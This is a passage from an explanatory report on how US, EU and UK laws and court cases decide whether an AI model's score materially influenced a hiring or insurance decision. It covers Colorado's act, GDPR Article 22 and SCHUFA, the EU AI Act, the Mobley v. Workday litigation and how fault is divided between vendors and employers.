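The second condition is simple to check when an employer has a written formula. Most recruiters don't use one, and someone who has read a score, a résumé and a work sample can't reliably say which mattered most to her. The third condition comes closest to describing influence, because it covers a recruiter who intended to invite an applicant but changed her mind when she saw the score. But unless she recorded her intention, nobody else would know that she had changed her mind because of the score.

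Illinois has a still narrower threshold for one of the duties it places on employers. They must collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity only if they rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews, according to a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis (2025). The duties to notify applicants and get their consent apply more widely.

### One hiring file under all three tests

Suppose a large employer uses the same process to hire salespeople in Denver, Los Angeles and New York City. A model scores every applicant's résumé out of 100, and a recruiter grades a phone interview and a work sample. The model's score counts for 40% of the total and each of the recruiter's grades for 30%. Applicants need 70 points to go forward, though the recruiter can make exceptions.

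One applicant gets 55 from the model, 80 for the interview and 70 for the work sample, for a total of 67. The recruiter looks at all three results, decides that he doesn't merit an exception, and rejects him. If the model had given him 63 instead of 55, his total would have been just over 70, so the model's score made a difference.

In Denver, the rules presume that the score materially influenced the rejection, because the recruiter saw it. The employer can show that she interviewed the applicant and graded his work, but its own formula gives the score 40% of the total, and a higher score would have been enough to prevent the rejection. The employer would therefore have great difficulty arguing that the score was trivial or had no effect. The applicant should receive a notice and can ask for a human review.

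In Los Angeles, the regulations don't apply because the recruiter understood the score, analysed it along with the interview and work sample, and could have made an exception. In New York City, Local Law 144 does apply because the score's 40% weight is greater than that of either other criterion.

The employer could avoid the New York law by giving each of the three results a weight of one-third. The applicant would still be rejected, with a total of 68.3. A model score of 60 would have raised his total to 70, so the model's score would still have changed the outcome, even though the city's test would no longer cover it.

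The results change with the process:

| How the employer rejects him | Colorado | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter applies the 40/30/30 formula and considers an exception | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Recruiter sees the score but uses no formula, and reviews everything else | Presumed covered; the employer can probably rebut this with good records | Not covered | Depends on whether the score outweighed every other factor or overruled her judgement |
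| Recruiter approves the model's top twenty in one click | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software rejects him before anyone looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software only summarises his résumé, and the recruiter decides | Probably not covered | Not covered if she analyses the relevant information | Probably not covered |

The three tests give the same result when nobody reviews the application properly. Their results differ mainly when a person considers a score along with other information, which is the most common arrangement and the one in which influence is hardest to measure.

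Fixed rules are another source of disagreement. New York City's law doesn't cover a knock-out question that a manager wrote, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence, because no statistical method produced it. Colorado's definition of the technology is broader, and the Chamber asked the department to confirm that simple cut-offs and "if-then" rules fall outside it.

### Insurers

Colorado's act covers insurance, but it treats insurers as complying "in the practice of insurance" if they are subject to an older state statute on algorithms and outside consumer data. The exemption doesn't extend to their hiring. Suppose a Colorado insurer uses one model to reject a homeowner and another to reject someone who applied to be an underwriter. The job applicant may be entitled under the new act to a notice about the model's role and a human review, while the homeowner has to rely on insurance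 law.

That older statute, passed in 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and certain other characteristics. It directs the state's insurance commissioner to make rules requiring insurers to explain how they use such data and models, check them for unfair discrimination, and report the results. Insurers have these duties even if an underwriter makes the final decision, but complying with them wouldn't show how much the model influenced the underwriter.

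The statute excludes most commercial insurance but covers business owners' policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. If the bakery were in Colorado and bought such a policy for $6,900, the statute would apply. The 2026 act protects individuals, so a company that owned a bakery would probably have no right to a notice under it.

The Colorado General Assembly also gave the commissioner power to adopt new rules on what insurers tell consumers, so homeowners may eventually get something similar to the new notices. An insurer that the older statute doesn't cover already has to send a rejection notice under the 2026 act when a model materially influenced the decision.

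Elsewhere, many states have adopted a model bulletin that the NAIC issued in December 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI systems, covering decisions that AI supports as well as those it makes. The controls should match the risk to consumers, which insurers should judge partly by how much humans are involved in the final decision. Having a human reviewer can therefore justify lighter controls, but the model still falls under the programme.

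This gives insurers a reason to find out how much their reviewers change the model's recommendations. If underwriters accept 99% of them without opening the files, their presence is a poor reason for lighter controls. The NAIC's draft questionnaire for examining insurers also covers models that only suggest an answer to a human decision-maker.

New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular in July 2024 on insurers' use of AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. It also covers systems that only supplement an underwriter's work. Insurers should test these systems for unfair discrimination and be able to explain how they work. When an insurer declines an applicant or charges more, it should give the specific reasons, the information it relied on and the source of that information. The insurer can't withhold these details because a vendor considers its model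 secret.

Neither the bulletin nor the circular requires a person to review every decision. An applicant in New York might therefore learn that the insurer declined the application because of two fires and a fryer, which is enough to dispute a mistake in the data. The stated reasons would be the same whether the underwriter weighed those facts herself or copied them from the model's explanation.

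## European and British rules on when a decision counts as automated

Colorado's duties apply once a model has more than a trivial influence on a decision, but the EU's main rule covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. At first sight, this exempts any employer or insurer that has a person sign off at the end.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are automatic refusals of online credit applications and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract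 and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

The GDPR protects individuals, so Article 22 could help a baker who trades in her own name, but not a company that owns a bakery.

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies a model's output and has no real influence on the result. The recruiter's daily click therefore would not take the haulage firm outside Article 22, although it would if "solely" were read literally. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Applying Article 22 therefore requires working out what the reviewer contributed. The guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate, so it is less clear how they apply to an underwriter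 who skims every file and changes one decision in a hundred.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered when a decision counts as automated in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights and said its customers made the actual decisions.

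The Court had to decide whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. It went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The Court gave the word a broad meaning, which can include calculating a probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met.
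3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, so this condition was met too.

The score therefore counts as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Treating the score as the decision matters most for attribution, because it meant the Court didn't need to examine what a loan officer did afterwards.

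The Court was also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

The weak point is the evidence that lenders drew strongly on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's description. A high refusal rate among people with low scores shows that lenders' decisions agreed with the score, but not that the score influenced them. In the earlier example of a randomised test, underwriters declined 95% of flagged applications when they saw the model's recommendation and 60% when they didn't. The 95% looks like "almost all cases", but the judgment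 doesn't specify whether a court should look at that figure or at the difference between the two.

### Scores for job applicants and life insurance

If an independent agency scored drivers and sold the scores to haulage firms that almost never interviewed low scorers, the agency itself would probably be making automated decisions, because the situation is close to SCHUFA. In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows also reads the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores.

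Most hiring software works differently. Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data for the controller. SCHUFA was a controller. A vendor that scores applicants only on an employer's instructions is usually a processor, which makes the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection. The gap that worried the Court is then much smaller, because the applicant can demand an explanation from the employer, and the employer can require the vendor to help. A court might still treat the score as a decision, since the Court's broad definition didn't depend on who calculated it, but the SCHUFA judgment leaves this question open.

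The phrase "in almost all cases" also works badly for hiring. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for ten jobs, the employer would have to reject at least 790 of the 800 with the lowest scores (98.75%), even if the scores were random numbers that nobody looked at. A court would learn more by comparing how often people with high and low scores get an interview, though some of any difference would reflect how good the candidates are.

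In life insurance, a poor score often leads to a higher premium rather than a refusal. Suppose an agency gives 100 applicants a poor score for life expectancy. The insurer refuses 20 of them, charges 70 of them more than the standard premium, and accepts ten at the standard premium. The score led to refusal in 20% of cases, but to either refusal or a higher premium in 90%. SCHUFA concerned refusals of credit, so it is uncertain how large an increase in premium would count as a significant effect. The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker still if a poor score only prompts the underwriter to request a medical examination whose results decide the case.

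Life insurers face a further restriction because they use health data. They can base a solely automated decision on such data only with the applicant's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, even if the decision is necessary for the contract.

### What the applicant can have explained

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

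The Court held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

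If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. A country can't have a general rule that trade secrets always override the person's right to an explanation.

A counterfactual about a score doesn't necessarily explain the final outcome. An insurer might tell an applicant that her score would have been acceptable if she had stopped smoking two years earlier. But if an underwriter considered the score alongside a medical report, the applicant still wouldn't know whether the better score would have gotten her the policy.

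The GDPR also guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If a recruiter reviews applications properly and no score itself counts as a decision, the employer may not have to give an explanation, even if the model changed half of the recruiter's decisions.

### Hiring and insurance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk according to their intended purpose, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The high-risk list includes systems for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as well as systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Home, car and commercial property insurance are not on the list, so the model that scores the bakery isn't high-risk.

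A system on the list can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. It must also do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
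- prepare for an assessment.

This exemption resembles Colorado's threshold, except that the system's developer makes and documents the assessment before selling the product. The assessment therefore can't depend on how much a particular recruiter relied on a particular score.

The exemption also never applies to a system that *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their health or performance at work. Scoring or ranking applicants is almost certainly profiling. A program that converts résumés to a standard layout or finds duplicate applications could qualify for the exemption. A tool that summarises résumés is harder to classify, because choosing which facts to include can amount to evaluating the applicant. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on how to classify systems.

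For high-risk systems, the developer must make human oversight possible, and the employer or insurer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

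These requirements give a reviewer the means to influence a decision, but the employer doesn't have to measure whether she ever does. The employer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs may include the model's output, but they don't have to include the reviewer's judgment before she saw it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring attribution. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the employer or insurer to explain a high-risk system's role in it and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, this right also covers decisions a person made with the system's help.

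### What applies now

In 2026, the EU postponed most of these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The rules for hiring tools and for life and health insurance models now apply from December 2, 2027. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards for compliance, according to the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2026).

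An applicant who demanded an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act today would probably fail. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, has been postponed, including the rules that define a high-risk system. Article 86 is outside the postponed part, but the right to an explanation depends on that definition.

A second proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR. The European Commission's draft of November 2025 would have turned Article 22 from a right into a list of permitted cases. It would also have let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

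The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have been unconvinced by the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to drop them. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks can't start until the European Parliament has its own. Article 22 therefore remains unamended.

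According to EDRi, another part of the Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse requests for personal data if people ask for reasons other than data protection. A rejected applicant who wants her score so that she can challenge the decision could have trouble getting it.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as interpreted in SCHUFA | In force and unamended |
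| AI Act: measures to support staff's understanding of AI | In force, in a revised form |
| AI Act: ban on most systems that infer emotions at work | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk hiring and insurance systems | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Proposed changes to the GDPR | Still under negotiation |
| UK's new rules on automated decisions | In force since February 5, 2026 |

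### What European regulators are doing

Employers can expect questions about Article 22 well before the AI Act's main duties begin. On November 11, 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement. The authorities will examine tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access. Each authority chooses whether to join, so how likely an employer is to be inspected will depend on the country.

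The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including property insurance models. The opinion explains what existing insurance law requires when insurers use AI, and creates no new duties. Under the opinion, insurers should assess the risk of each use and then choose proportionate measures, including record-keeping, explainability and human oversight.

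EIOPA lets insurers combine these measures, so an insurer that can't fully explain a model might rely more on human oversight. That works only if the underwriter has her own information about the case. If she has only an unexplained score of 410, she has little basis for disagreeing with it.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new provisions don't apply to decisions made before February 5, 2026.

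The act also makes solely automated decisions easier to use. The law firm blog Inside Privacy quotes the UK regulator, the ICO, as describing a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer can now let software reject applicants in more circumstances, provided it tells them about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and have a person intervene. Employers therefore have less reason to employ someone just to approve the software's decisions. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive information such as health data, according to Slaughter and May, so life insurers gain less from the change.

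In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to the law firm Wiggin, the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning. Removing 800 of 1,000 applicants before a recruiter sees them would probably count as 800 decisions, even if a person later chose everyone the employer hired.

A reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to a summary of the ICO's position published by Chambers. A manager who only hears appeals does not make the original rejection a human decision, because it has already taken effect. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently.

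British courts can take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU. A UK agency that sells scores therefore can't be sure whether producing a score legally counts as making a decision.

### Evidence that a reviewer did more than confirm

Suppose a retailer's software proposes 2,000 rejections a month, and the retailer says a recruiter reviews each one. Her job description shows she has authority. Timestamps can show whether the rejection emails went out before her review. If they did, she had no meaningful involvement in those rejections, however carefully she read the files later.

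The time a reviewer spends on each application often helps show whether she considered the relevant information. At four seconds each, she would finish 2,000 applications in a little over two hours and couldn't have done so. At two minutes each, the work would take about 67 hours, which is possible within a month, though the time alone doesn't prove that she read the files.

Reversals are better evidence when her reasons refer to facts in the file. If she reversed 40 of the 2,000 rejections and noted in many of them that the software had missed relevant experience, she did more than confirm the software's decisions. If she reversed none, the software may have been right every time, and the retailer would have to test her with invented applications containing planted mistakes to find out whether she reads the files.

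Neither EU nor UK law sets a minimum number of reversals for human involvement to count as meaningful, and a high number doesn't prove that it is. A recruiter who reversed every tenth of 2,000 monthly rejections without opening the files would change 200 outcomes without being meaningfully involved.

If an EU employer buys scores from an independent agency and its recruiter almost never advances anyone with a low one, the agency's score could count as a decision under SCHUFA, even if the recruiter reads every file. To show that the score doesn't determine the outcome, the employer could hide it on a random sample of applications and check whether the recruiter rejects the same kinds of applicants.

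## Who is liable when a model and a person both took part

When rejecting an applicant breaks discrimination law, the employer can blame the software and the vendor can blame the employer. Long before hiring software existed, US courts dealt with a similar problem between people, in cases where one employee recommended a dismissal for an unlawful reason and a colleague with no such motive carried it out.

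### Cat's paw liability

Lawyers call these *cat's paw* cases, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. By his account, which the jury believed, two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a written warning under a rule that didn't exist, and the other later accused him of violating the warning. The vice president of human resources, who had nothing against reservists, reviewed his personnel file and fired him.

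The jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the vice president had looked beyond what the supervisors told her, so they had not had "singular influence" over her decision.

The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor who is hostile to military service acts on that hostility to get an employee dismissed, and the act is a *proximate cause* of the dismissal, meaning a cause linked to it directly enough to count legally. The vice president's own judgment was also a proximate cause, but an injury can have more than one.

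The hospital argued that an independent investigation should protect it, but the Court refused to adopt that as a rule. An employer escapes liability if it proves that its investigation led to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. If the investigator takes the report into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it, the report may still be a cause. The Court reasoned that a decision-maker who relies on a biased supervisor's facts has in effect delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor. Under the hospital's rule, an employer could shield itself by having an isolated official read each file before signing.

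Justice Alito agreed that Staub should win, but would have protected an employer whose decision-maker was warned of possible bias, investigated reasonably and found too little evidence of it. Neither his approach nor the majority's would protect an employer whose official approves a recommendation without examining it.

### A model has no motive

The Court's reasoning about causation applies easily to a model. If a recruiter rejects someone after reading a generated summary that omits two years of relevant work, her judgment doesn't break the causal chain, because she took her facts from the summary.

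The requirement of intent is harder to apply, because *Staub* requires a person who acted for a discriminatory reason and intended the result. Suppose a manager sets a screening tool to mark down reservists, and a recruiter who doesn't know this rejects the people with low scores. The doctrine fits this case well, because the manager corresponds to the supervisor in *Staub* and the score to the warning.

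The cat's paw theory of liability fits poorly when a model has learned from past discrimination. Recruiters who turned away reservists between 2017 and 2022 acted for a bad reason, but they probably didn't intend a future model to reject someone in 2026. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital, the Supreme Court said that an employer isn't liable merely because a dismissal was a foreseeable result of a biased act.

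An employer that keeps using a tool after an audit finds that it harms a protected group may still lack the intent that some discrimination claims require. Under federal appeals court precedent in California, knowing that a policy causes such harm doesn't by itself prove intent to discriminate. Applicants who challenge a model therefore rely mainly on claims that don't require proof of intent.

### Intent and unequal effects

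A *disparate treatment* claim alleges intentional discrimination, while a *disparate impact* claim alleges that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. To prove disparate impact, the claimant has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, half of them over 40. A tool passes 150 of the younger applicants and 75 of the older ones, and a recruiter then invites one in five from each group to interview, or 30 younger and 15 older applicants. The recruiter treated the groups alike, so the tool caused the disparity. If the tool had instead passed 100 from each group and the recruiter had still invited 30 and 15, the recruiter would have caused the disparity.

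The claimant thus has to show that the model affected the group's results, which an experiment or good records can reveal. Nobody has to establish at that stage whether a particular older applicant would have gotten an interview. Even if the claimant proves a disparity, the employer can still try to justify the practice.

An ordinary mistake isn't discrimination, so the haulage driver whose dates the tool misread has no claim under these laws unless, for example, the tool misreads older applicants' dates more often.

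### Mobley v. Workday

A major test of vendor liability began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of human resources software. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Federal discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a vendor could be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, Judge Rita Lin reasoned, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 isn't an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no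 part in determining whom to hire.

Judge Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers didn't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Unless the vendor could be held liable as the employer's agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

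The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it finds candidates for employers. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed, but a judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling established only that those claims were plausible.

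Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley at that stage and cited guidance that it later deleted.

In May 2025, the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. The group covers people whom Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 and did not recommend. They qualify only if the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically.

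Workday objected that employers use its features differently. Judge Lin answered that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question common to all the applicants, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. Applicants who seek an order stopping the practice need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply again. They don't have to show that they would have gotten the job, though their qualifications could matter if they want damages. Her ruling therefore postponed much of the question of whether to attribute each rejection to the model or to a person.

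In March 2026, the judge in Mobley v. Workday ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims for age discrimination, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. By late April, both sides had finished arguing over whether an appeals court should consider that question immediately, according to *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026).

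On June 22, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday's liability under that law would rest on its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also let one applicant argue that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a new race claim and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

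### Workday's defence

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that they look only at job qualifications, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". In a 2025 brief, Workday compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word, which each customer buys off the shelf and operates itself. Employers can disable or ignore the AI features, and a person can still read every application.

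According to the brief, instant rejections can also come from knock-out questions. For example, an employer can set the software to reject anyone unwilling to relocate, and it will send the email immediately. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. is therefore good evidence that nobody reviewed the application just then, but it doesn't show whether a model or a knock-out question was responsible.

Workday went further on November 10, 2026, when it opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

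- For the overwhelming majority of those people, there is no evidence that the AI features scored or screened them at all.
- The three disputed features came from two companies, learned from different data, and work differently for each customer.
- Recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday acted as an agent only job by job.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
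- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The first argument is strong, since a tool can't have disadvantaged someone it never assessed. It also matters who holds the records. In 2025, Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can identify the score that one feature gave an applicant.

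The comparison of employers is weaker. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply, so finding both outcomes in both groups reveals little. A useful comparison would need the interview rates of similar older and younger applicants, with the features on and off. The lack of expert evidence on causation could hurt the plaintiffs more, because they have to prove that the tools caused a disparity.

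The judge will hear both matters on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members will have to bring their claims individually. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Scores as consumer reports

Two job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in a California court in January 2026. Eightfold sells software that allegedly gathers data about applicants and scores their likely success in a job from zero to five. The applicants say these scores are *consumer reports* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that governs credit and background checks. Their case therefore doesn't depend on proving discrimination. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

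If the applicants are right, employers would need permission to obtain a score. They would also have to give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and the applicant could dispute errors. That would help the haulage driver more than discrimination law does, because he might see the wrong dates in time to correct them.

The theory is most plausible when a vendor gathers outside information about people and supplies it to employers, and weaker when a tool only reads the applications an employer receives. Even if a score is a consumer report, the employer has to provide a copy before rejecting an applicant only if the rejection is based at least partly on that score. The Supreme Court has interpreted almost the same wording in an insurance case.

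### Insurance pricing

*Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007) concerned insurers' duty to notify customers who are charged more "based in whole or in part on" a consumer report. The Court read "based on" to mean that the report must be a but-for cause of the higher price. GEICO, one of the insurers, had calculated that a customer named Ajene Edo would have paid the same premium with a neutral credit score. His score had therefore not raised his premium, and GEICO owed him no notice.

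The result depends on which price Edo's is compared with. He might have paid less with an excellent credit score, but the Court used the price GEICO would have charged if it had ignored his credit. GEICO could make that comparison because it set the price with a formula. When an underwriter considers the score along with other facts, the insurer can't recalculate her judgment in the same way.

Customers have also challenged insurance pricing on disparate impact grounds. In *DeHoyos v. Allstate* (2003), a federal appeals court let minority customers pursue a claim that Allstate's credit scoring made them pay more. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the scoring was discriminatory.

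### Claims review at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Two health insurance cases contain the most detailed allegations about how reviewers work with a system's output. Both concern decisions about paying for care rather than underwriting, and the claims below about review times and targets are unproven allegations.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, patients say that Cigna's software flagged claims whose diagnosis wasn't on the approved list for the treatment, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches. Based on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, they allege that doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If the figures are right, the doctors had the authority to decide but couldn't have read more than a small fraction of the files.

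Cigna says the software is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that it is not AI. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction and disciplined those who didn't. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff under such a target would have almost no room to use their judgment, even if their job descriptions allowed it.

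The complaint also alleges that patients won over 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be read as the model's error rate. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract survived because the policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors make the decisions. When a company promises that a person will decide, the model's influence can become a contractual issue, even if no law requires human review.

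### How Colorado divides fault

From January 2027, Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires courts to allocate relative fault between a model's developer and its deployer, such as a vendor and an employer, when someone sues under the state's discrimination laws over a decision that the model materially influenced.

The Colorado General Assembly made a vendor liable under this part of the act only if the employer used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, marketed, configured or agreed to, and the output materially influenced the decision. If an employer uses a scheduling tool's data to rank applicants, against the vendor's instructions, the vendor isn't liable under this part. The employer remains liable for its own acts and omissions.

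The act voids contract clauses that make one party cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions involving these tools. Without this rule, large vendors might use their contracts to pass the cost of their liability on to customers. A vendor can still rely on such a clause if the employer used the tool in an unintended way and the vendor had given its customers the required documentation. Either party can buy insurance against the risk.

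Under the act, employers can't use the software as an excuse for breaking other laws either. A similar rule for discrimination claims took effect in Connecticut on October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

The act doesn't specify how to measure relative fault, and the measures of influence described earlier can't determine it. Suppose a tool wrongly marks down older applicants. The vendor knows this and tells employers to have someone read every low-scoring application, but one employer doesn't. An applicant whom a reader would have invited to interview is rejected, sues, and wins $200,000. A correct score or a proper reading would have prevented the rejection, so each failure was a but-for cause, and the Shapley method would divide the outcome equally between them. A court might still assign most of the fault to the employer for ignoring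 the instruction, or to the vendor for selling a tool it knew was faulty.

An employer also has conflicting incentives in how it describes its reviewers' work. To avoid the act's duties on notices and appeals, it would want to show that its recruiter reached her own conclusion. If an applicant sues, it may want to show that she relied on the score, so that the vendor bears part of the fault. The vendor would then have good reason to ask for the logs the employer kept to prove her independence.

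## Whether people improve on the model's recommendation

A reviewer can strongly influence decisions and still make them worse. An organisation choosing how much weight to give her judgement needs to know whether it is right more often than the model's recommendation when the two differ.

When reviewers override a model's yes-or-no recommendations, the number of correct decisions increases only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose an underwriter overrides 100 recommendations to accept or decline, correcting 45 errors and introducing 55. The insurer ends up with ten fewer correct decisions than if it had followed the model every time. The cases where she agreed with the model don't affect this comparison, because those decisions would have been the same without her.

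Overrides can improve decisions overall if they are limited to cases where the reviewer has information the model lacks. Suppose 30 of the underwriter's 100 overrides were based on a fact the model lacked, such as the bakery's new extinguishing system, and 24 of those were right. The other 70 were based on her impression of facts the model also had, and only 21 were right. If the insurer had allowed only overrides that cited a new fact, she would have corrected 24 decisions and made six correct ones wrong. The insurer would have had a net gain of 18 correct decisions instead of a net loss of ten.

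A count also treats all mistakes as equally costly. If each of the original 45 corrections avoided $10,000 in claims, and each of the 55 mistakes lost $2,000 in profit, the overrides left the insurer $340,000 better off.

### Formula against judgement

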